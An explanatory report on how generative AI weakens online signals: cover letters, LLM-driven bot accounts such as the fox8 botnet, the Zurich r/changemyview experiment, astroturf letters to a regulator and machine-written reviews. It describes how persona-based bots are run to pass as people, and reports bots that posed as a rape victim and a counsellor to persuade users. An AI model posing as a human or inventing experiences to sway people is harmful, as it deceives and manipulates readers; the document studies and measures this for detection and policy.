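Before ChatGPT, the same applicant wrote a more tailored letter when she spent longer on it, and hired workers with more tailored letters were more likely to finish with a five-star rating. Afterwards, letters' scores varied more than before, and employers could still tell good letters from bad ones. But tailoring no longer predicted five-star work, though time spent still did. Letters from before ChatGPT averaged 5.2 out of 18, while those written with the site's tool averaged 11.9. Among the letters written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

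A comparison over three and a half years can pick up other changes, such as the rise in the average number of applications per job from 29 to 63. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers a shorter period on the same site, from January to September 2023, and uses a simpler measure of tailoring based on shared keywords. After the site launched its tool, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52%, and the decline began within a month.

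The link also fell by 36% for letters written without the tool. Some of those applicants may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers couldn't see who had used what, so people who wrote their own letters probably lost credit too. The two studies support each other on timing and direction, but because they cover the same platform, they are weaker evidence about hiring elsewhere.

### What Galdin and Silbert simulated

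The data don't include workers' ability, so Galdin and Silbert couldn't measure directly whether employers hired worse workers. To estimate this, they built a model of the market before ChatGPT and inferred each applicant's ability from their asking price and effort. They then simulated the same market as if letters took no effort to write and carried no information.

In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because they paid less for weaker workers, and the combined gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%. The decline was small partly because applicants saved time on letters. Spence had already noted that signalling can take so much effort that everyone would be better off without it.

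The change in who gets hired has two causes. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when employers relied more on price. And the characteristics employers could still see, such as reputation and country, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

The 19% figure is best read as the effect of a complete collapse, which hadn't happened by 2024. A better letter was still worth $14.85 that year. If employers relied more on price, as in the simulation, the lowest bidder should also win more often, but the lowest bidder's share of awarded jobs fell from 24% to 16%. Doubling the number of applicants could lower that share by itself, so the decline doesn't refute the model, but it doesn't support the simulated hiring effects either.

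### When cheap writing helps honest people

Generative AI also helps people who have something to say but struggle to say it. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) model when this benefit outweighs the damage. If AI improves experts' pitches much more than non-experts', the gap between them widens and evaluators make fewer mistakes. If AI helps both about equally, or helps non-experts somewhat more, evaluators make more mistakes.

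They tested this in 2023 with 343 people, who wrote job applications or start-up pitches first without ChatGPT and then with it. Each person wrote in a field they knew and in one they didn't. Another 801 people with relevant experience judged which writers were experts. Access to ChatGPT increased the judges' errors by 4% to 9% overall, but it made judgements of writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurate. The researchers suggest that experts in those countries knew the English terms of their own field and could steer the chatbot, while non-experts lacked both the language and the subject knowledge.

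So the reply holds when poor writing was hiding knowledge or an opinion the reader wanted, as with the Polish engineer, but it fails when AI supplies what the reader was looking for. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found that the tool increased tailoring most for applicants who had written the least tailored letters. Someone faking a comment is an extreme case, because he has no reaction to express and the model makes up the whole reaction.

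Galdin and Silbert argue that AI can improve communication when people write to inform, for instance to explain what kinds of jobs they want, but that it destroys signals when they write to persuade. Competition pushes people to persuade, and a post's comment section is competitive if commenters want to be noticed.

### When readers can switch to other signals

When a signal stops working, readers can turn to others. On Freelancer.com they turned to reputation, a score based on past jobs and reviews. The link between reputation and callbacks strengthened by 22% after the tool's launch, according to Cui and colleagues. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the value of a reputation one standard deviation higher rose from $28 to $46. Evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment wanted background checks and market research 6% to 9% more when writers could use ChatGPT. *Labor market signals* (2026)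 found that recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on high-quality letters written by people, though this helps only if recruiters can recognise those letters.

Switching seems to have worked reasonably well on Freelancer.com, at least at first. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring rates, job completion rates or wages in the months after the launch. This suggests that the quality of hired workers did not fall sharply, although workers can complete a job without doing it well.

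Switching to another signal works only where one exists and is harder to fake. Freelancer.com displays a detailed work history for each applicant, but a school leaver looking for a first job and a new account on a social network have no history to show. Relying on history also favours people who already have one. Before ChatGPT, 71% of the applicants in Galdin and Silbert's data had never won a job on the site, and a tailored letter was one of the few ways they could stand out.

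Readers also have to notice that a signal has failed before they stop relying on it. Employers who had hired on the site in the three months before the launch had seen earlier applicants' letters and, in some cases, the finished work. They cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about 51%, compared with 28% for other employers. Someone who reads forty comments on LinkedIn almost never finds out which ones were genuine, so she has little to learn from. Ranking software keeps rewarding comments until someone changes its weights.

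## Bot accounts that write comments and hold conversations

A bot account is an account that software runs wholly or mostly and that passes for a person. Until a few years ago, replying to a suspicious comment with a question was a fairly good way to detect a bot, because bots usually followed scripts that rarely covered the question. Bots that use language models can answer and keep replying for as long as the reader likes.

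### How a language-model bot works

A scripted bot follows rules its operator wrote. For example, it might like any post that contains the word "hiring" and add one of twenty stock comments. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 215 papers, contrasts such bots with newer ones that write personal, relevant text and adapt to the people they talk to.

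With a language model, the operator writes a persona instead of a list of comments. The persona might be a recruitment manager in Leeds who has two children and distrusts fads. Software then looks for threads where such a person would have something to say, such as the recruiter's post about take-home tests. It sends the model the persona, the post and the comments so far, and requests the next comment. If somebody replies, the software sends everything again with the new message added, because the model keeps nothing between requests. The bot's memory is a stored record of earlier messages, which keeps details such as the number of children consistent from week to week.

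Researchers build similar bots for simulations. In *BotVerse*, Allegrini and Spognardi (2026) gave their bots personas, memory and human-like hours of activity, and fed them live posts from Bluesky. The bots could talk only to each other, because the researchers considered it unethical to study them on a real network.

Operators who give a model a persona only partly control the opinions it expresses. Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, took threads about the 2016 American election from two Reddit forums, one for Hillary Clinton's supporters and one for Donald Trump's. They removed a comment from each thread and had GPT-4 write a replacement. When they gave the model an invented history of supporting the forum's candidate, over half of its comments supported the candidate. When the invented history was hostile, fewer than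 30% of its comments opposed the candidate. GPT-4's developer trains it to avoid controversy, so other models may produce opposing comments more often. This limit doesn't hinder operators who only want to make a post look popular, because they don't need comments that argue.

### The fox8 botnet

The first well-documented network of such bots was discovered because its operator was careless. Commercial chatbots decline some requests with a standard phrase, and software that posts whatever the model returns will post the refusal too. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model" in posts from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 posts from 9,112 accounts.

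Most of these accounts probably belonged to people rather than bots. Yang and Menczer checked a sample of 100 by hand, and about three quarters seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which looked like news outlets, took all their articles from real publishers and urged visitors to install suspicious software. The researchers collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of these sites and named the network fox8 after one of them.

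The accounts averaged 74 followers and about 150 posts, mostly about cryptocurrency, and some showed stolen selfies. Roughly a quarter of their posts were original, 36% were replies and the rest were reposts. Most of the accounts were over seven years old, but the websites were registered only in February 2023, so the operator may have bought or taken over old accounts, which cost far more than new ones.

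The 1,205 refusals that the bots posted give some idea of what the operator wanted. About 81% were refusals to write something harmful or hateful. Models refuse hostile requests far more often than friendly ones, so hostile requests are over-represented in this sample, and the figure doesn't show that the bots mostly wrote abuse. Another 12% came from requests that the model couldn't carry out, such as opening a particular tweet to reply to it, which suggests that the operator was using ChatGPT for conversation as well as for posts.

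Botometer, a tool that scores Twitter accounts on over 1,000 features, rated nearly all of the 1,140 bots as human, though its training predated ChatGPT. A text detector from OpenAI separated the bots from 1,140 human accounts reasonably well when Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over all of each account's posts.

Yang and Menczer then tried the detector on 1,986 randomly chosen English-language accounts, and it flagged 815 of them, or 41%. They examined the 250 accounts with the highest scores, and only a few looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short messages, and the detector gave high scores to "thank you" and "amen". It had worked when tested on equal numbers of bots and people, but it was close to useless on the platform, where they believed such bots were still rare.

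Apart from the refusals, the connections between the fox8 accounts gave them away, because they followed and replied to each other like accounts in older spam networks. Each followed about 13 others in the network. Two fox8 accounts were about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts outside the network that had also posted the telltale phrase.

### Comments under other people's posts

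Newer bots may have dropped that structure too. The NATO centre's report on its 2025 experiment, by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, includes an analysis by Cyabra, which sells fake-account detection. Cyabra compared fake accounts from 2018 to 2023 with a collection from 2024 and 2025, drawn from X, Facebook, TikTok and VKontakte.

The older accounts mostly posted on their own pages, added hashtags and reacted to each other. This produced many posts and reactions but seldom reached real people. In the newer campaigns, according to Cyabra, fake accounts comment under posts by journalists, influencers and politicians, where an audience already exists. Their comments match the tone and subject of the post. The accounts also use fewer hashtags, interact less with each other and post little at a time. Cyabra concludes that a small number of well-placed comments can now have more effect than a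 large closed network.

The account is plausible, and fox8 fits between the two periods. But it is almost entirely descriptive, with no figures for how much any of these habits changed. Cyabra's analysts did the manual checking, and the company benefits if customers believe that older methods no longer work. Cyabra can also compare only the fakes it has found, so a change in what its software looks for can be mistaken for a change in what the bots do.

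Conversational bots seem to have added to the supply of fake comments without replacing older spam bots. The accounts that delivered the fake engagement the Riga researchers bought in 2025 were largely recycled spam bots.

### Can readers tell the difference?

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can recognise a whole discussion written by a model. Participants saw real Reddit posts, each with two conversations side by side, matched in length and structure. Reddit users had written one, and either GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B had written the other. The researchers simply instructed the models to behave like Reddit users, without giving them personas. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 1,205 judgements from 203 participants.

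Participants picked the human conversation 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama (56%). If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the machine's version, then they recognised it in 22% of pairs overall, 32% with GPT-4o and 12% with Llama.

The researchers point out that participants were wrong 39% of the time, above the 30% that people often treat as a pass in Alan Turing's original test. The comparison is loose, since a judge in Turing's test asks questions, while these participants only read. But they had an easier task than someone scrolling through LinkedIn, because they knew that one conversation was fake and could compare it with a genuine one. The experiment also used models from 2024, and current ones are much more capable.

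Longer conversations weren't reliably easier to judge. Participants did best with eight comments, but with sixteen they were back near chance, perhaps because they got tired. The 58 most successful participants mostly relied on style. About half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour, and others noticed excessive formality or politeness. Several complained that the machine's answers were too long, although the researchers had told the models to match the human word counts. The answers may have seemed long because they had less content in the same number of words.

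In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng, Carley and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They used language models to generate a network of bots, with personas, tweets and interactions, and compared it with data on real bots and real people. The generated bots differed from both in their language and patterns of interaction.

These findings are compatible because Bouleimen and colleagues asked people to read a few comments, whereas Ng and colleagues measured a whole network. Cirulli and colleagues found both results in one dataset. They could hardly tell GPT-4's comments from real ones by reading samples, but the two groups separated clearly once software had converted each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

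A small difference between bots' and people's writing can identify a bot over many comments, even if it is useless in a single one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people's comments contain sarcasm and 20% of a bot's do. A single comment without sarcasm is only 1.14 times as likely to come from the bot (80% divided by 70%), so a reader can infer almost nothing from it. But if a platform finds sarcasm in 40 of 200 comments from one account, and the comments are independent, that record is about 170 times as likely to come from the bot as from a person.

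In practice the advantage is smaller. The fox8 detector also averaged over many posts, and it failed partly because many random accounts had hardly any. An operator who spreads comments over more accounts leaves fewer per account to measure. Ng and colleagues also tested bots they had built themselves, and a different model or persona could differ from people in other ways. Still, the platform has evidence that readers lack, including each account's history, so it may still detect bots that readers can't.

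### What a labelled bot did on Weibo

A bot's comments can prompt people to comment too. The clearest evidence comes from Weibo, a large Chinese microblogging platform. Weibo runs a language-model bot called CommentRobot, which comments publicly under users' posts. The platform doesn't disguise the bot, so its comments aren't faked human engagement. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) describes a study of the bot's effects by Yang Gao, Maggie Mengqing Zhang and Mikhail Lysyakov, which covered over 106,000 posts by 64,000 users from January 2024.

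Users requested a comment by tagging the bot, which could answer only about 40% of the posts. The researchers could therefore compare posts that received a bot comment with posts that had requested one but didn't get it. Posts with a bot comment received 23% more comments and 11% more likes. Much of the extra discussion was between people. Bot comments worked better when they were relevant and contained social cues.

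The effect is small in absolute terms. Users in the study had averaged roughly three to four comments a post, so a 23% increase is about one extra comment at most. Users who got a bot comment didn't go on to post more often, though more frequent posting was presumably part of what Weibo had hoped for.

Weibo didn't choose at random which requests to answer, so some of the difference may come from the posts themselves. Gao and colleagues also found that the bot increased engagement in many alternative analyses and in a randomised experiment on 348 active users. But some of the alternative estimates implied more than a tenfold increase, which is hard to believe, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

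If a hidden bot has a similar effect, a fake comment sometimes prompts a genuine one that the post would not otherwise have received.

### The undisclosed bots on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested hidden bots on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly 4 million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". A delta takes some humility to give, so it is stronger evidence of a real reaction than a like.

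From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used their accounts to comment on 1,061 posts without disclosing that a model had written the comments. For each post, models drafted sixteen replies and another model chose one. A researcher checked the chosen reply for harmful content before it was posted. The researchers reported the results anonymously in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

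| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People on the forum | 2.7% | 2–3% |
| Model that saw only the post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Model that also had a profile of the poster | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |

The profiles listed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from earlier posts. They made no clear difference, since the intervals with and without a profile overlap almost entirely. The model earned deltas at about six times the human rate even when it had only the text of the post.

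That ratio probably overstates how much better the model argued. The researchers dropped every post that its author or the moderators later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061, and they don't say whether they filtered the human comparison the same way. People who leave their posts up may award deltas more readily. Each bot comment was also the best of sixteen drafts, while some human replies are surely one-line objections.

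The bots also lied about who they were. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the forum's moderators, who said the accounts claimed, among other things, to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Invented experience can persuade people when an argument alone wouldn't. The lies make the experiment a more realistic test of fake comments, because a dishonest operator would do the same, but they also mean the deltas don't measure reasoning alone.

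The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a lower rate of 7.7%, based on 137 deltas from 1,783 comments. That comment total is larger than the number of posts, so it presumably includes follow-up replies, and the 7.7% rate can't be compared directly with the human rate of 2.7%. On either count, the bots earned many deltas, along with over 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. The bots' comments were faked signals that induced engagement from users in the form of deltas.

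According to the researchers, no user suggested that a machine had written the comments. This is limited evidence that users were fooled, since someone who suspected a bot could have stopped replying without saying so.

Members were furious when the moderators told them about the experiment in April 2025. The forum bans AI-written comments, and nobody had agreed to take part. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that telling users would have made the study impossible. The university's ethics committee had approved the work. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit threatened to sue.

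The researchers have a strong argument for keeping individual users in the dark, because people who know they are talking to a bot will react differently. That doesn't explain why they never asked the moderators, who say they regularly help researchers who approach them first. The moderators also noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without posting anything. But nobody can award a delta on a copy, so such a test measures only how people or models rate the arguments afterwards.

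Critics also objected to the damage to the forum itself. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people there would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. If they don't, members who write their own arguments will have to convince readers that they are human.

The study remains a preliminary write-up. The Decoder reported that the researchers scrapped it, and they closed public access to the extended abstract, but Retraction Watch had kept a copy. As a result, no reviewer or outside team has been able to check the sixfold figure against the full data.

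### Letters in residents' names

Public bodies also treat comments as evidence of what people want, and commenters usually need only a name and an email address. In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles region voted on rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It usually receives fewer than ten comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing these rules. Its board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

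A public affairs consultant had hired a firm that advertises an AI-powered platform for such campaigns, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the regulator's staff became suspicious and contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied; two said they had sent the letters, and three knew nothing about them.

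Some people's names appeared on letters without their knowledge, but five replies are too few to estimate how many. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, since people asked about a letter they never wrote may be more or less likely to reply than people who did write one.

Whether AI wrote the letters is disputed. The original reports suggested that it had, but the firm's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that the firm offers it to clients for personalising messages. He says the firm contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 letters would mean that about 4% responded, which isn't implausible. One letter thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted. Agency staff also found several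 messages that came from a single address at the firm but carried different people's names, though a platform that sends letters on behalf of willing users could legitimately produce that pattern.

In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate an AI astroturf campaign, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club supported the rules, so it is a party to the dispute. It also describes a San Francisco-area campaign, run on another platform that uses AI, in which the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten people's names appeared on emails without their consent.

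These cases depend on whether the person consented. A resident who reads a machine-written letter, agrees with it and presses "send" has given AI-assisted feedback, and her opposition is real. If she never saw the letter sent in her name, it is a faked signal, whether a model or a lobbyist wrote it. AI mainly makes the two harder to tell apart. An official can recognise 20,000 copies of a form letter as one campaign and discount them, but 20,000 differently worded letters look as if 20,000 people wrote them independently.

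The letters' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the flood of letters almost certainly influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge the rules in court, and the consultant said almost 40 local governments were among the opponents.

### Why nobody knows how many bots there are

Platforms and security companies regularly report large numbers of bot accounts. In July 2026 X removed 42,000 accounts over automated AI replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). In August X said it had found 200,000 accounts linked to a Chinese bot farm. News outlets reported this mainly as a campaign against AI data centres in the United States.

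Moon's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (2026) reports that only 200 of those accounts, or one in a thousand, focused on data centres. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* says they had followers in the thousands, which is tiny for a national debate. X said the operators had used ChatGPT to write the material. But 24matins' *Sur X, 200.000 bots visaient le débat américain sur l'IA et l'énergie* (2026) pointed out that the worry about electricity prices was real and older than the campaign. Elon Musk, who controls X, also runs an AI company that builds data centres, so X had a reason to draw attention to foreign opponents of them. Its announcement is decent evidence that a large network existed, but it does very little to show that opposition to data centres is fake.

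Other figures come from companies that sell bot detection, such as Cyabra. After a Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025, Cyabra classified 22% of 3,622 profiles in the online discussion as inauthentic. In November 2026, WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* reported Cyabra's claim that up to one in four replies on X about the race for governor of Georgia came from inauthentic accounts. Cyabra couldn't determine who ran them or why they attacked both candidates.

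The "up to one in four" figure applies to the worst periods, including the week of a debate, not to the whole campaign. It is also a share of replies, and a few busy accounts can write many of them. If 5% of the accounts in a discussion are fake and each replies six times as often as a real user, they produce 24% of the replies. "Inauthentic" also covers accounts run by people, such as a paid worker with ten false names, as well as language-model bots.

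Errors in detection matter even more. A share of flagged accounts can be corrected if the error rates are known:

actual share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the stronger detector from the earlier example (95% of fakes caught, 5% false alarms) flags 25% of replies, about 22% are fake. If the weaker one (70% caught, 20% false alarms) flags 25%, 10% are fake. A detector with a 25% false-alarm rate could flag that many even if none were fake. Cyabra examines accounts as well as text and may be much more accurate, but outsiders can't correct its figures without knowing its error rates on the discussion in question.

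Those rates are hard for anyone to establish. Xiong and colleagues cite one study in which a detector was over 98% accurate and another in which up to 29.6% of language-model bots escaped detection. Researchers get such figures by testing detectors on accounts they already know to be bots or humans, and the fox8 study shows what can go wrong when they move from a test set to the open platform.

Investigators can't reliably estimate the total number of bots from the ones they catch. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting how many tagged fish turn up in the next. If one search found 1,000 bots, a second found 800 and 200 appeared in both, the same method would give an estimate of 4,000. But the method assumes that every bot is about equally easy to catch. Yang and Menczer found the fox8 botnet only because its operator didn't filter out the language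 model's refusals, and they suspected that more careful operators were running other networks. Bots that no current search can find would be missing from both searches and therefore from the estimate.

Platforms are in the best position to identify bots because they can see phone numbers, devices and log-in patterns. But they mostly publish how many accounts they removed. That number rises both when a platform looks harder and when more bots arrive, and it doesn't include the bots that remain. Outside researchers have lost much of their access to platform data. Twitter ended the free data service that Yang and Menczer had used. They warned in 2023 that repeating their study might become impossible.

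## Product and business reviews

People expect reviewers to have bought the product or used the business. Some shops mark reviews from confirmed buyers as verified purchases, a protection that comments on social networks lack. But a fake review can earn more than a fake comment, because reviews affect what people buy. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) describes research by the review site Trustpilot, which found that reviews now matter commercially beyond review sites because more people use AI to research purchases. That conclusion is plausible, although it benefits Trustpilot.

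### The parts of a fake review

A fake review needs text, an account to post it from and, on some sites, proof of purchase. It then has to survive moderation. If P is the cost of obtaining proof of purchase, the earlier formula becomes

C = (A/n + H + T + P) / r

Language models reduce both the cost of human labour (H) and the cost of machine text (T). *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) found that Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products averaged 30 words. That is about the length of the comments in the earlier cost example, so the text costs almost nothing.

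Long before language models, sellers got reviews with proof of purchase by paying real customers. Osborne (2026), in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the campaign group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers who offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews, often through Facebook. Before ChatGPT appeared, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio studied this market on Amazon. Reviewers recruited in private Facebook groups bought the product, posted five stars and got their money back, so each review was tied to a real purchase. Ratings rose while sellers were buying reviews and fell after they stopped, as more one-star reviews came in, which suggested that the products were often poor. Amazon deleted many of the paid reviews, but only after sellers had benefited.

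A refunded purchase costs the seller less than the retail price. For example, a seller might offer a kettle for $30 that costs $10 to make and deliver, with a platform fee of $4.50. If he refunds the reviewer the full $30, he loses only the $10 and the fee, or $14.50. If he also pays the reviewer a $5 commission, the review costs him $19.50. If the platform deletes half of these reviews, each one that remains costs him $39.

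Language models have barely changed the cost of a fake review on sites that require proof of purchase. If a chatbot saves the reviewer enough time that she accepts $4 instead of $5, the total cost falls by only 5%.

Language models matter more on sites that don't ask for proof of purchase, especially to someone who needs many reviews. In a case against a home-repair company, Premium Home Service, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company invented five-star reviews to dilute one-star reviews from real customers. A business with ten one-star reviews needs 30 five-star reviews to raise its average to 4 stars, and 70 to raise it to 4.5. Writing 70 reviews that don't resemble each other used to be tedious, but a model can do it in minutes. The faker still has to pay for accounts to post them from.

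### Can shoppers recognise machine-written reviews?

Meng and colleagues tested whether people could tell real Amazon reviews from AI-written ones. They used 25 real reviews and 25 that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from product descriptions, following instructions to imitate ordinary Amazon reviews. The researchers asked 288 British adults to imagine that they worked in Amazon's quality assurance department. The participants read all 50 reviews in random order, each beside information about the product, labelled each one real or fake, and rated their confidence.

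Participants correctly identified reviews as real or fake 50.82% of the time. Individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The average has a standard error of about half a point, so it isn't clearly different from guessing. Participants recognised 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the fakes, because they called most reviews of both kinds real.

Participants flagged 35.8% of fake reviews and 34.2% of real ones, so a flag provided almost no evidence that a review was fake. If one review in ten is fake, a participant's flag raises the chance that the flagged review is fake from 10% to 10.4%.

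Participants' average confidence was about 67%, but those who were more confident, knew more about language models, or spent longer on each review were no more accurate. Younger participants did slightly better than older ones. Participants got no feedback on their answers, and their accuracy rose a little during the test before levelling off at around 51.5%.

Participants were also more likely to call a real review fake the higher its rating was, and fake negative reviews were especially likely to fool them. Models could therefore be useful for attacking competitors as well as for promoting one's own products.

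The test was in one respect harder than judging reviews while shopping, because participants couldn't see the reviewer's history, a purchase badge or the product's other reviews. It also used only 25 fakes, all from one model. The fakes averaged 66 words and the real reviews 36, although a few very long fakes probably account for much of that gap. Meng and colleagues found no significant difference in length, but 25 reviews of each kind may have been too few to detect a moderate one.

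Meng and colleagues cite Kovács's (2024) earlier study of restaurant reviews as evidence that people struggle to recognise machine-written text, and that detectors may fail when their developers don't know which model produced the fakes.

These results cast doubt on some official advice. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Fake and misleading reviews*, which tells shoppers to trust their instincts and be wary of reviews that feel "a bit too slick". But instinct did not help people spot reviews that a model had written in a casual style. The CMA's suggestion to compare several sites is better, because a faker would have to post on all of them to fool the shopper.

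### Asking a chatbot instead

Meng and colleagues gave the same task to seven language models, three times each. The models' accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50.0%.

| Model | Accuracy | Real reviews recognised | Fakes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-o1 | 50.0% | 100% | 1% |
| Grok-3 | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0% | 89% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 48.0% | 84% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 48.0% | 87% | 8% |
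| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.0% | 39% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.6% | 80% | 7% |

The models that scored 50% did so by calling nearly everything real. The o1 model had written the fakes itself, yet it recognised a fake only once in 75 attempts. Overall the models caught about 9% of the fakes, a quarter of the rate for people, and their average confidence was even higher, at 86%. Gemma's low score is inconsistent with the rest of its row and may be a mistake, because recognising 80% of real reviews and 7% of fakes would give an accuracy of about 43%.

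All seven models date from early 2025 or earlier. Newer models may judge reviews better but may also write more convincing fakes. The experiment shows that a model can be good at writing fake reviews without being able to recognise them.

### A detector with a nearly perfect score

Software trained specifically to recognise machine-written reviews can do far better, at least on reviews like those in its training data. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, had six language models write 78,724 reviews of businesses. They based each on a short summary of a real Google review from before 2018, early enough to be sure that a person had written it. They then trained a detector on some of the real and generated reviews and tested it on others.

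The detector had an F1 score of 99.98%. F1 falls when a detector misses machine-written text or flags human text as machine-written. On RAID, an outside benchmark of text from other sources, it scored 30% on Reddit posts, 36% on news and 41% on film reviews.

The change of subject and style seems to have mattered more than the change of model. Schäfer and colleagues also generated reviews with three models that the detector had never seen, and it scored over 99%, even when the reviews were about health apps instead of local businesses. But they reused the same prompts, whereas a faker would write different ones, and they acknowledge that the detector may have learned traces of the prompts.

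Another detector, trained on news articles, made the opposite error and labelled every Google review as machine-written, including the real ones.

Training on more kinds of text helped. A detector trained on the Google reviews and all three parts of RAID scored at least 95% on each. So a platform can probably build a good detector if it has examples of the fakes it will face, but it has to keep collecting examples as fakers change their methods. It can only collect fakes it has already recognised, perhaps by the accounts that posted them.

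The training data also differ from everyday reviews. Most training reviews had at least 100 words, while only a tenth of the Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues examined had more than 60. The detector did slightly worse on reviews of 20 to 100 words, though it still scored over 99%. The human examples all date from before chatbots existed and came from people who had written at least ten reviews. The data therefore included no reviews that genuine customers had written with a chatbot's help.

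### Why "AI-written" doesn't mean "fake"

That customer matters because a review is fake if it misrepresents someone's experience, whoever wrote the text.

| | The reviewer had the experience | Nobody had the experience |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the text | A customer describes her new kettle | An employee poses as a customer |
| A model wrote the text | A customer has a chatbot turn her notes into a review | Software invents a customer |

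A text detector identifies machine-written reviews, but a shopper wants to know which reviews are fake. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reviews, 100 are fake. A model wrote 40 of the fakes and helped with 90 of the 900 genuine reviews. A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag 130 reviews, but only 40 of them, or 31%, would be fake. It would also miss the 60 fakes that people wrote.

The experiment by Meng and colleagues has the same limitation. Their "real" reviews were human-written ones from Amazon, and sellers could have paid for some of them. A participant who correctly called a paid review fake would have been marked wrong.

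Reviews from refunded buyers are hard to classify as genuine or fake. A woman who was refunded for a kettle does own it and may like it, but she had to give it five stars to get the refund. Proof of purchase can't confirm that she chose the rating freely.

### How common fake reviews are

Review sites publish how many fake reviews they remove, usually in annual transparency reports such as the one Trustpilot released in November 2026. As with bot accounts, the number removed doesn't show how many remain. A review site also has a commercial interest in looking vigilant without making its reviews look unreliable.

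A 2023 study for the UK government estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake, and that most of the fakes were positive. Meng and colleagues note that the study counted reviews as fake if they didn't reflect a genuine experience, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The government had less to gain from a high estimate than a detection company would, although it was preparing to legislate against fake reviews. The study was too early to measure much effect from ChatGPT.

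The CMA repeats a much higher figure, that up to 50% of online reviews are fake, and credits it to Truth Engine, a fake-review detection product. Truth Engine's seller, like Cyabra, benefits when the problem looks large. "Up to 50%" could also be true even if the overall share were 10%.

Surveys of shoppers don't establish how common fake reviews are, because people who can't tell fake reviews from real ones can't say how many they have read. In one survey that the CMA cites, 87% of consumers believed they had read fake reviews, and they may well have.

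The share of reviews written by AI is even less certain. Schäfer and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yang that used over 6,000 Amazon reviews, including 1,116 labelled by hand as AI-generated. If readers can't identify AI-written reviews better than chance, hand labels are a weak basis for estimating that share. Yang's classifier could separate the two labelled groups well, but it may partly have learned which reviews looked machine-written to the person labelling them.

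### What the law prohibits

In the United States, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* took effect in October 2024. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned several review practices since April 2025. The table draws on the announcement by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and, for the American rule, on a summary in *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), a guide from the trade publication Everything-PR.

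| Practice | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Bans writing, buying, selling or spreading them, including AI-generated ones | Bans obtaining or posting them |
| Paid reviews | Bans payment that depends on a positive or negative opinion | Bans them unless they are clearly marked |
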